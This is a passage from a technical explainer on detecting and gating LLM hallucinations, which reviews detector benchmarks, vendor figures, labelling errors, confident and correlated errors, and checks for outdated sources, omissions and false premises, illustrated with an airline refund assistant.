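Under the 1 percent limit, most flags are right, but more than half of the hallucinations reach the user. This can be tolerable when the model rarely errs. If 20 percent of the answers contained a hallucination, as in the airline's original example, the version without reasoning would release 792 right answers and 107 wrong ones, so about 12 percent of the released answers would be wrong.

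Reasoning raised Lynx-8B's accuracy at the default cut-off from 72 to 83 percent, but lowered its recall when false alarms were limited to 1 percent. Chegini and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the model putting nearly all its scores close to 0 or 1 after reasoning, even when it is wrong. A correct answer can therefore get the same near-certain "FAIL" as a hallucination. The difference in recall almost disappears at false-alarm rates of 3 and 5 percent, where recall is between 53 and 61 percent with or without reasoning. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, averaging the scores from with and without reasoning caught 58 percent of hallucinations at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 52 percent without reasoning and 39 percent with it.

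Detection rates varied widely around these averages from one dataset to another. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate and without reasoning, Lynx-8B caught 69 percent of the hallucinations in answers to questions about COVID-19, 31 percent in RAGTruth (answers and summaries based on retrieved text) and 4 percent in DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. The researchers also set each cut-off using the test answers, so a developer may get a different false-alarm rate in practice.

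Stated confidence, the figure a model writes down, did worse than token probabilities. On the safety task, QwQ-32B without reasoning caught 31 percent of unsafe texts at a 1 percent false alarm rate using token probabilities, and 10 percent using stated confidence. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to its coarse steps, and OpenAI's repeated precision figures suggest the same limitation.

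### Detectors on shared tests

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors by running them on the same four collections of summaries, which people had checked against the source. AggreFact contains summaries from systems that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries from models such as GPT-3.5, and FaithBench, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built, contains summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o.

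The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound summaries that the detector passes. Guessing scores 50 percent.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

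Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, so their poor result for it is more credible than a good one would have been. The drop on FaithBench overstates how much harder newer models' errors are to detect. FaithBench uses articles that were chosen because existing detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed about their summaries.

A developer can't tell from balanced accuracy whether a detector is more likely to miss hallucinations or to flag sound text. Tamber and colleagues report these errors separately for their own method, FaithJudge, which gives a judge model other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the hallucinations in each. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries (19 percent) and flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13 percent). The method needs labelled examples for each source document, so it wouldn't work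 for an open-ended assistant, but an airline that answers thousands of questions from one refund policy could supply those examples.

Some later tests cast doubt on older results. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's activations or repeated samples. Four of its six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. A probe that scores equally well on HaluEval may only be detecting differences in wording.

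On RAGTruth, where the prompt gives no such clue, all 22 methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. The 85 percent that GPT-4o reached on RAGTruth summaries is not directly comparable, because GPT-4o compared each summary with its source. The labelled answers in RAGTruth come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the activations that Hussain and Kantarcioglu recorded probably came from models reading text they had not written. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these methods as general checkers than against using a probe on a model's own answers.

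Two probes trained on labelled answers did much better on HaluBench, with AUROCs of about 0.91, while the methods that use no labels stayed near chance. But HaluBench takes part of its material from HaluEval, so it may share some of the older dataset's faults.

Few results for current models separate false alarms from misses. The most encouraging comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. On real reviews, where hallucinations are rare, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of 20 hallucinations (85 percent), with a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. Because there were only 20 hallucinations, its true recall could be as low as 62 percent or as high as 97 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, the measured rates would make about 94 percent of its flags correct, compared with 16 percent for OpenAI's default judge. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, caught all 20 after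 training on the benchmark, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1 percent.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports weaker results for a detector that monitors an answer while the model generates it. The model, LLaDA, fills in its text over 128 steps instead of writing from left to right. With false alarms limited to 30 percent, the detector caught 66 percent of the errors on TriviaQA, 69 percent on HotpotQA and 88 percent on PopQA, three sets of factual questions. The paper cautions that developers need to check whether they can accept a 30 percent ceiling.

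These studies can't be merged into one ranking. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection benchmarks, notes that detectors under the same name often solve different problems, with some judging a whole response and others a single claim or a few words. What a good score means also depends on how a benchmark's builders collect and label errors. *OpenHalDet* (2026) tries to remove one source of confusion by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same settings.

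### Figures from companies that sell detectors

When Amazon announced its grounding check in 2024, it claimed that the check could filter more than 75 percent of hallucinations in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents, according to BigDATAwire. The vendor's recall figure means little without a false-alarm rate, because blocking three out of four answers at random would also catch about 75 percent of hallucinations.

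Blue Guardrails tested the hallucination detector it sells against six others on PlaceboBench, its own set of 483 answers to questions from healthcare professionals. Seven language models wrote the answers from European drug regulators' documents, and people marked the hallucinations. The company's *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports 94.4 percent accuracy for its own detector and between 53.6 percent (Vectara's) and 62.3 percent (Amazon's) for the others.

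Blue Guardrails compares the rival tools with a detector that flags every answer, which would be right about 45 percent of the time. A detector that flagged nothing would therefore be right about 55 percent of the time, more often than Vectara's. Vectara's low accuracy may be partly due to the choice of cut-off. For Amazon, Vectara and the open-source tool RAGAS, Blue Guardrails used the cut-off with the best F1. When a detector ranks answers poorly and nearly half of them contain hallucinations, F1 is often highest if the detector flags almost everything, which lowers accuracy. Microsoft's Azure detector ran on only 294 of the 483 answers because it could not accept the longer documents.

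The gap of more than 30 points therefore needs confirmation from someone who sells neither kind of tool, although the rivals may still work poorly on medical documents. Another seller's comparison also favors its own products. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks two of the company's detectors first, ahead of Google's and Microsoft's.

Outside tests of commercial detectors are few and small. In *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, Ermut tested three products on 100 answers, half of them hallucinated. Weights & Biases' detector judged 91 correctly and Arize Phoenix's judged 90. If a detector were 91 percent accurate on both hallucinated and correct answers, and 5 percent of answers were hallucinated, only about a third of the answers it flagged would be hallucinations.

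Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a collection of published results, lists Vectara's detector at 100 percent precision and 26.9 percent recall. If these second-hand figures are accurate, the detector raised no false alarms on that test but missed nearly three in four hallucinations.

### When the labels are wrong

Every rate so far assumes that the labels are right. People don't always agree on them, particularly when a claim is implied instead of stated. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human graders on 50 samples of text about companies' finances. The detector missed only 1.1 percent of overt hallucinations but 45.7 percent of unsupported implicit claims. The graders' agreement on the implicit claims was only 0.451 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Other graders might have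 agreed with the detector on some of those misses.

A detector's measured error rates also depend on how the benchmark's labels are grouped. FaithBench has four labels: consistent, unwanted, benign (true, but absent from the article) and questionable. The error rates given above for FaithJudge leave out benign and questionable summaries. Bao and colleagues' original evaluation counted benign summaries as sound and questionable ones as hallucinated. Scoring the same FaithJudge verdicts that way raises its miss rate from 19 to 22 percent and its false-alarm rate from 13 to 21 percent.

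Many studies avoid human grading by comparing the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order, and studies often label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference answer is "30 days", the answer "Passengers have a month" would be labeled a hallucination because the two share no words.

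*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how the method of labelling answers affects detectors' results. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered three sets of questions, and the researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral's answers to real Google queries, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9 percent, which is the difference divided by the lower figure, but the drop from 0.852 is 31 percent.

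Not every score was inflated. Semantic entropy's average score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral's answers but rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, on Llama's.

Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to test which method's labels were more reliable. ROUGE and the judge each caught 96 percent of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74 percent for the judge, so even the judge is an imperfect standard. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

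Length explains much of ROUGE's failure. Answers of more than 100 tokens got ROUGE scores below 0.3 whether or not they were right, so a detector that only tracks length appears to find hallucinations. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964, though the answers contained no new claims. Wrong answers also tended to be longer by the judge's labels, so length does help identify them. When the models first saw five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers ranked Mistral's answers with an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

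Li and colleagues' limit on false alarms, described earlier, rests on similar word-overlap labels in most of their tests.

Labelling errors distort a detector's measured recall most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, a detector flags exactly those 50, and graders mislabel 3 percent of all answers at random. The graders will label about 28 correct answers as hallucinations and 1 or 2 hallucinations as correct. The detector then appears to catch only about 48 of 77 hallucinations, or 63 percent, although it made no mistakes. An airline that wants to verify 95 percent recall when 5 percent of answers contain hallucinations therefore needs graders who mislabel far fewer than 3 percent of answers. A second grader could recheck every answer on which the detector and the first grader disagree.

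### Detection without labelled errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a detector only on correct statements, which would avoid the expense of grading, can't work in general.

Their mathematical model has an infinite list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. One of them, K, is the real world. A language model is represented by the set G of statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives the statements in K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. It can check whether a given statement belongs to any possible world and whether the language model can produce it. After each step, it classifies the language model as hallucinating or not. It succeeds if, from some point on, its classifications are always right.

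Their first theorem shows that such a detector exists if and only if a learner could identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. A learner that has found the real world can detect hallucinations by checking each of the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner with a detector can find the real world by treating each possible world as a language model. It rules out worlds that lack a statement it has already seen and worlds that the detector flags as hallucinating. Eventually, the first world left on the list is the real one. The mathematician Dana Angluin established in 1980 when such learning is possible, and few lists of worlds meet her condition.

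For example, suppose a model produces a series of numbered statements, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n.

1. The detector sees statement 1 again and again. If only that statement is true, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually say so.
2. Statement 2 then appears, and the stream repeats statements 1 and 2. If only those two are true, the detector must eventually say "hallucinates" again.
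3. The stream continues in this way, adding a new statement each time the detector has said "hallucinates".

Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times. A detector that avoided this mistake would, for some n, fail in the world where only the first n statements are true.

(The paper's own example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, is mistaken. A learner can identify that world, because the smallest number that ever appears is i.)

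In their second theorem, the detector receives a stream of all statements, true and false, each correctly labeled. Detection is then always possible. Whenever a false statement appears, the detector checks whether the model produces it. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements must eventually appear in the stream, so the detector will find it. The detector never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate.

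The result supports grading wrong answers as well as right ones, but it sets no limit on the accuracy of a practical gate. The detector in the theorem has to reach a final, correct verdict on the whole model, whatever the order of the evidence, whereas the airline's gate judges one answer at a time and is allowed some errors. The gate can also check the refund policy and find that "30 days" is unsupported. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection is likely to be harder, because their theoretical model leaves out prompts, errors in the training data and computational limits. That is plausible for a detector that must never fail, but it doesn't follow for one that is allowed to miss 5 percent of hallucinations.

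The positive theorem doesn't guarantee a useful detector either, because it doesn't limit how long the detector may take. The false statement the detector needs could be the billionth in the stream. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, how much computation it takes, and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong. They also suggest the less demanding goal of deciding whether the share of hallucinations exceeds a given threshold, which is closer to what an airline would ask of its assistant.

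## Wrong answers that pass the gate

A slightly higher cut-off would have blocked 23 of the 35 wrong answers that the airline's gate released. The other 12 scored above even that cut-off, as did 588 right answers. No cut-off can block a wrong answer that scores as high as the best right ones without blocking those too. Catching it takes a different check, and which one depends on how the error arose.

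### Confident errors at a cut-off of 0.95

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a cut-off of 0.95 in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to five pairs of open models and scored each answer by its length-normalised token probability. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been through initial training, and the assistant made from it by post-training. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

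| Model | Base: released | Base: released answers that are wrong | Assistant: released | Assistant: released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 3.2% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 3.7% | 39% | 23.5% |

With the base models, a cut-off of 0.95 kept the error rate among released answers below 5 percent, but it released at most 13 percent of all answers. An airline would use the assistants instead, because a base model continues text rather than following instructions. With the assistants, the same cut-off released two to four times as many answers, and between one in ten and one in four of those were wrong.

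Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training. Part of that rise came from releasing more answers, but the error rate among released answers also rose 3- to 10-fold.

The chat format explains only some of the increase. Given the same plain prompts as the base models, three of the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. These multiples are uncertain because the paper gives two different counts for the same setting (1,768 and 924 confident errors for Qwen3-8B in chat format). But the assistants did worse in every comparison.

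Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. An airline might see the same pattern in questions about rarely sold fares or small airports, and could grade extra answers on those topics.

Defences applied after training helped little. The researchers tried five, including a cautious prompt, asking the model to correct itself, and sampling several answers. With settings that kept at least 97 percent of the right answers, these removed at most about 8 percent of the confident errors. Changing the preference training helped more. This training rewards a model for widening the gap between the probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the researchers limited that gap. For Mistral-7B, the limit removed up to 35 percent of the confident errors that standard preference training produced, but only a developer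 who can retrain the model can use it.

### When every sample agrees

To catch confident errors, a second check can sample more answers and require them to agree. In Huang and colleagues' test, however, the assistants repeated the same false name for 68 percent of their confident errors when they answered ten more times. If that share holds for Qwen3-8B, and the check blocks no right answers, requiring agreement would lower the share of its released answers that are wrong only from 25.6 to about 19 percent.

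Semantic entropy has the same weakness, made worse by a scale that stops at zero. Suppose all ten samples mean the same thing for 500 of 1,000 answers, so those 500 have an entropy of exactly zero, and 60 of them are wrong. The strictest possible cut-off releases all 500, with an error rate of 12 percent. A looser cut-off adds answers that are usually less reliable. The airline therefore can't get the error rate much below 12 percent without blocking every answer.

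Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions had almost no semantic entropy, and that these included both right and wrong answers. They call this the "confidently wrong" regime, and how much it matters depends on the model. On the same questions, semantic entropy kept the error rate among released answers close to the target for Llama 3.2 3B but missed the target by a wide margin for Gemma 3 4B.

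An error floor among a model's most confident answers can also make a tuned gate miss its target. Suppose 12 percent of those answers are wrong, and the airline wants 5 percent. There is a 28 percent chance that the ten highest-scoring answers in the tuning set are all right. The tuning procedure may then choose a cut-off that passes only those ten. On new questions, the error rate among answers above that cut-off is 12 percent.

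In newer commercial models, how many wrong answers pass the gate depends partly on how the scorer groups answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of questions. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on ambiguous trivia to 99 percent on summaries of financial texts.

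The samples probably agreed less often than the 99 percent figure suggests. The researchers, at the bank BNY, grouped answers by cosine similarity, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar vectors. For GPT-5.4 on those summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that used the similarities directly, without grouping the answers, reached 0.75. So the samples did differ, but the grouping step discarded the differences. A stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing could preserve some of those differences.

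Token probabilities can help when there is only one group. On six of the seven datasets, the typical single-group hallucination had more token uncertainty than the typical single-group correct answer. For GPT-5.4's answers to reading-comprehension questions, a score based on token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.48 for semantic entropy. But 21 to 56 percent of single-group hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the median correct answer. Each dataset has 30 to 200 examples, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

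Sampling temperature also affects how well agreement catches wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for assistants. Phillips and colleagues measured between 0.75 and 0.88 on trivia for four models, at least three of which are assistants. One likely reason for the difference is that the first group sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the second at 1. A lower temperature makes samples more alike, so more wrong answers appear unanimous. An airline that uses agreement as a check should not lower the temperature to get more consistent samples.

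### What a probe adds

Phillips and colleagues tried to separate unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones using a probe on the model's hidden state just before the first word of the answer. For Qwen, probe scores varied widely among questions with zero semantic entropy, and those with wrong answers often scored as riskier. A second small classifier then combined the probe's score with semantic entropy.

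They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). From each set, they used 700 questions to train the classifiers, 150 to tune the cut-off and 150 to test it. They repeated the tuning for every target error rate from 5 to 30 percent. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the target and the actual error rate among released answers to the test questions.

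| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | With probe | BioASQ: entropy | With probe | MedicalQA: entropy | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 38.9 | 59.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 53.2 |

The paper concludes that adding the probe generally makes a gate more reliable and names semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. The table supports a weaker claim, since the gap shrank in only 5 of the 12 cases and the AUROC improved in only 5. On trivia, the average gap across the four models fell from 8.4 to 5.3 points, almost entirely because of Gemma. On BioASQ, it rose from 10.9 to 15.6 points, mostly because of Qwen. With 150 test questions per cell, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

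The probe was a much better addition to the average token probability. It raised the AUROC in 10 of 12 cases and shrank the gap in 8. For Ministral on BioASQ, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.0 points, about as small as with semantic entropy but without extra samples. This is the study's strongest practical result, at least for developers who can read hidden states.

The four models themselves were too weak on MedicalQA, answering only 17 to 23 percent of its questions correctly. Meeting a 5 percent error target therefore meant finding a few reliable answers among a large majority of wrong ones, and the probe had few right answers to learn from. Some of the largest gaps may come from gates that released no answers, because the researchers then recorded the model's overall error rate as the gap.

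The paper lists other limits. All the questions have short answers, and the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in long answers or larger models. The classifier that combines the two scores was trained on the same questions as the probe, so its training data slightly overstates how reliable the probe will be on new questions.

Huang and colleagues checked which word Mistral-7B would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. Confident right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path and settled only in the last 15 percent of the layers. Hidden states may still contain a warning that an answer is wrong, because this method shows only which word ranks first at each layer, and a probe can use other information in the hidden state.

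### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong on a question that it answers correctly when the prompt is different. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three steps.

1. They asked a question six times, once with the most likely words and five times with some randomness. If every answer matched the reference exactly, they counted the model as knowing the answer.
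2. They asked again after a harmless-looking introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a hard test, with a few spelling mistakes in the text.
3. If the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy.

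Researchers in one study set the threshold between certain and uncertain where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as certain. For example, the assistant version of Mistral-7B named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts, including 56 that ask for help or give ordinary instructions. Even an instruction to be truthful and accurate could trigger an error. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first step, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after that instruction. Across four kinds of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to 4 to 14 percent of the questions they "knew", and 9 to 43 percent of those errors were high-certainty.

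Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of known questions that produced a confident error. For the base version of Mistral-7B, with the natural prompts and token probability as the measure, that share was about 0.9 percent for the trivia questions and 3.6 percent for the Google queries. An airline that accepts a 5 percent error rate could tolerate the first figure, but the second would use up most of its allowance.

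Establishing what a model knows is difficult. The researchers tested their classification by adding a correction to the model's activations, computed from the average difference between right and wrong answers. A correction like this adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On trivia, it fixed 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of the others. This difference supports the classification, but the correction left most errors of both kinds in place. The model also saw three sample questions with answers in the first step and only one in the later prompts, so having fewer examples may explain some of the changed answers.

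Some of the high-certainty errors may also be right answers marked wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six example errors. One is the answer "species richness" for the measure of how many species live in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but species richness is the usual name. Another is "Molly Parker" for the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which she did in the 2018 remake. A model should be certain when it is right, so mislabelled answers would raise the share of errors made with high certainty. The follow-up's manual check found only one mislabelled answer in forty, but it covered all errors, not just the certain ones.

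Larger models and post-trained models still made confident errors. Gemma 2's certainty in its errors was about the same with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion. The base Mistral model gave about 20 percent of its errors a probability of at least 0.5, while the assistant version gave about 20 percent of its errors a probability of at least 0.9. All these models are from 2024.

Asking the question again in different words should expose many such errors. When Simhi and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt, only 29 to 47 percent of the questions that went wrong under either one went wrong under both. High-certainty errors recurred more often than randomly selected errors. On Google queries, with certainty measured by token probability, 26 to 41 percent recurred under a second prompt, compared with 5 to 14 percent for random sets of the same size. A probe trained on extra examples of high-certainty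 errors caught only 1 to 5 percent more of them than existing methods.

### Checking with a different model

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the airline has another model answer each question and releases the assistant's answer only if the two answers match. Suppose also that each model is right 80 percent of the time and that each question has three plausible wrong answers.

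| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Second model also wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 13 | 72 |
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Released error rate | 2.0% | 9.1% |

In the second column, the models tend to fail on the same questions, and when both fail they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time instead of a third. If the airline used the second model to grade the released answers, it would find no errors, because that model agrees with all of them.

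The 60 percent figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

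Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A stronger judge from the assistant's own family can therefore make a gate appear safer than it is.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The paper concludes that reliability must come from better models or from sources, not from consensus.

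That conclusion applies to voting, which always picks an answer, but a gate can withhold one when the models disagree. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6 percent. A gate that required all 15 to agree could therefore release wrong answers to at most 1.6 percent of the questions. If half the questions got a unanimous answer, at most 3.2 percent of the released answers would be wrong. However, this gate needs 15 answers per question, and the models might all agree on far fewer than half of the questions.

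*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors are a poor guide to errors on factual questions, though. If three models each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three make the same error, even if 70 percent was the best possible estimate.

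Sampling several models can still beat sampling one model repeatedly. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools samples from different models and computes the entropy over all of them. The same calculation with a single model fails when that model repeats its mistake. Pooling did substantially better for many combinations of models, but an airline would have to test its own combination.

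An option that takes less compute is to have a second model calculate how probable the assistant's answer is, without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) treats low probability as a warning. The paper describes this check as a complement to measuring agreement between samples and does not claim that the check always works better.

A second model is probably most useful for catching errors on questions the first model can answer correctly. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions both could answer, the sets of questions they got wrong overlapped by only 9 to 16 percent. A misconception common in both models' training text is much more likely to get past the second model.

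### Faithful answers to the wrong source

A grounding check can catch an error that every model shares, but not an error in the source. If the refund page is out of date, sampling more answers doesn't help either, because the model receives the same page each time, and a judge that receives that page will mark the outdated answer as correct.

Such errors also set a minimum for the released error rate. Suppose 12 of the airline's 400 help pages are out of date, every question depends on one page, and passengers' questions are spread evenly over the pages. If every answer that repeats an outdated page is wrong and passes the gate, about 3 percent of released answers will be wrong from this cause at any cut-off. To keep the total at 5 percent, the gate has to limit errors among the other answers to about 2 percent.

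A retrieved page can also be correct but apply to someone else. Suppose a passenger with a flexible ticket has 30 days, but the search returns the page for standard tickets, which gives 14. The answer "You have 14 days" matches the page and responds to her question, so it passes both the grounding and relevance checks. The checker can catch the error if it receives the complete claim "A passenger with a flexible ticket has 14 days", because the page for standard tickets doesn't support it. The system can build such a claim by adding the fare, route and date from the booking.

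To avoid answers based on outdated pages, the airline can give each page an expiry date and remove it from the search when that date passes. It can also check deadlines and prices in the answer against the system that processes refunds, since that system has to apply the current rule. A developer can test these checks by adding an expired page to a test collection and asking about the rule that changed. Graders should mark answers against the current rule. If they use the retrieved page instead, they will label every outdated answer as correct, and the cut-off will be too lax.

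### Supported statements that mislead

Suppose the policy says that passengers can claim a refund within 14 days, but those who booked through an agency must claim from the agency. The assistant tells an agency customer, "You can claim a refund within 14 days. Use the form on our website." The policy supports the first sentence, and the website supports the second because the form exists. The passenger fills in the form, waits for a reply and misses the deadline with the agency.

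A grounding check starts from the answer and looks for support in the source, so it doesn't test for what the answer leaves out. A check for omissions starts from the conditions in the source, picks out those that apply to the passenger, and tests whether the answer includes each one. For common questions, staff can list the required conditions themselves. A refund answer might need the deadline, the place to claim and any exception for the passenger's type of booking. An answer that leaves out the exception fails, even if the source supports everything it says.

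Deciding which conditions apply is the hard part. If the check requires every exception in the policy, answers become so long that passengers overlook the sentence they need. Removing low-scoring claims can also cause an omission, as when Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left only one of the four men called John Estes. An omission check should therefore run after any filter.

Faulty reasoning can also produce a wrong answer that passes the gate. The assistant might write: "We pay refunds to the original card. Your card has expired. You therefore can't receive a refund." The first two sentences are true, but the third doesn't follow, because a bank can often redirect a payment to a replacement card. A checker that tests one sentence at a time may label the conclusion neutral, and a lenient one may accept it as a reasonable inference.

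Calculations are the easiest to check because ordinary software can repeat them. If the cancellation was on 3 March and the limit is 14 days, a program can work out the deadline and compare it with the date in the answer. The airline can also write eligibility rules as code. For other arguments, a checker needs the premises and the conclusion together to judge whether the conclusion follows. TokenHD, described earlier, does something like this for maths, though less reliably when an unfamiliar model wrote the solution.

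### Questions with a false premise or no answer

A passenger who is owed a refund but no compensation may ask, "Where do I send the form for my 600-euro compensation?" The assistant replies with the correct address for compensation claims. The address is the same in all ten samples, matches the source, and passes a second model's check. None of these checks tests the passenger's mistaken assumption that she is owed compensation.

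The system has to check a question's assumptions before answering it. A separate step can list the assumptions, in this case that the passenger is owed 600 euros, and compare each one with the policy and the booking. If one is wrong, the assistant should correct it instead of answering. Comparing only the answer with the source would catch the error if the assistant restated the assumption ("You are owed 600 euros; send the form to..."), but a short reply leaves it out.

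Other questions have no answer yet, such as whether a flight in three weeks will leave on time. A model may still answer yes in every sample because most flights leave on time. The system can look for the fact it needs before answering, and decline if no source could contain it. When a question is ambiguous, like the one about "my flight" from a passenger with two bookings, the system should ask which flight the passenger means.

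A gate tuned only on questions with known answers may not work on questions that have a false premise or no answer. In Chauhan's tests, for example, one probe worked on trivia but not on unanswerable questions. The tuning set should therefore include false-premise and unanswerable questions in the proportions that passengers ask them, and graders should count any direct answer to them as wrong. Suppose 3 percent of passengers' questions have a false premise, and the assistant answers all of those with high confidence. If the tuning set contains none, the airline will underestimate its errors by about 30 in every 1,000 questions.
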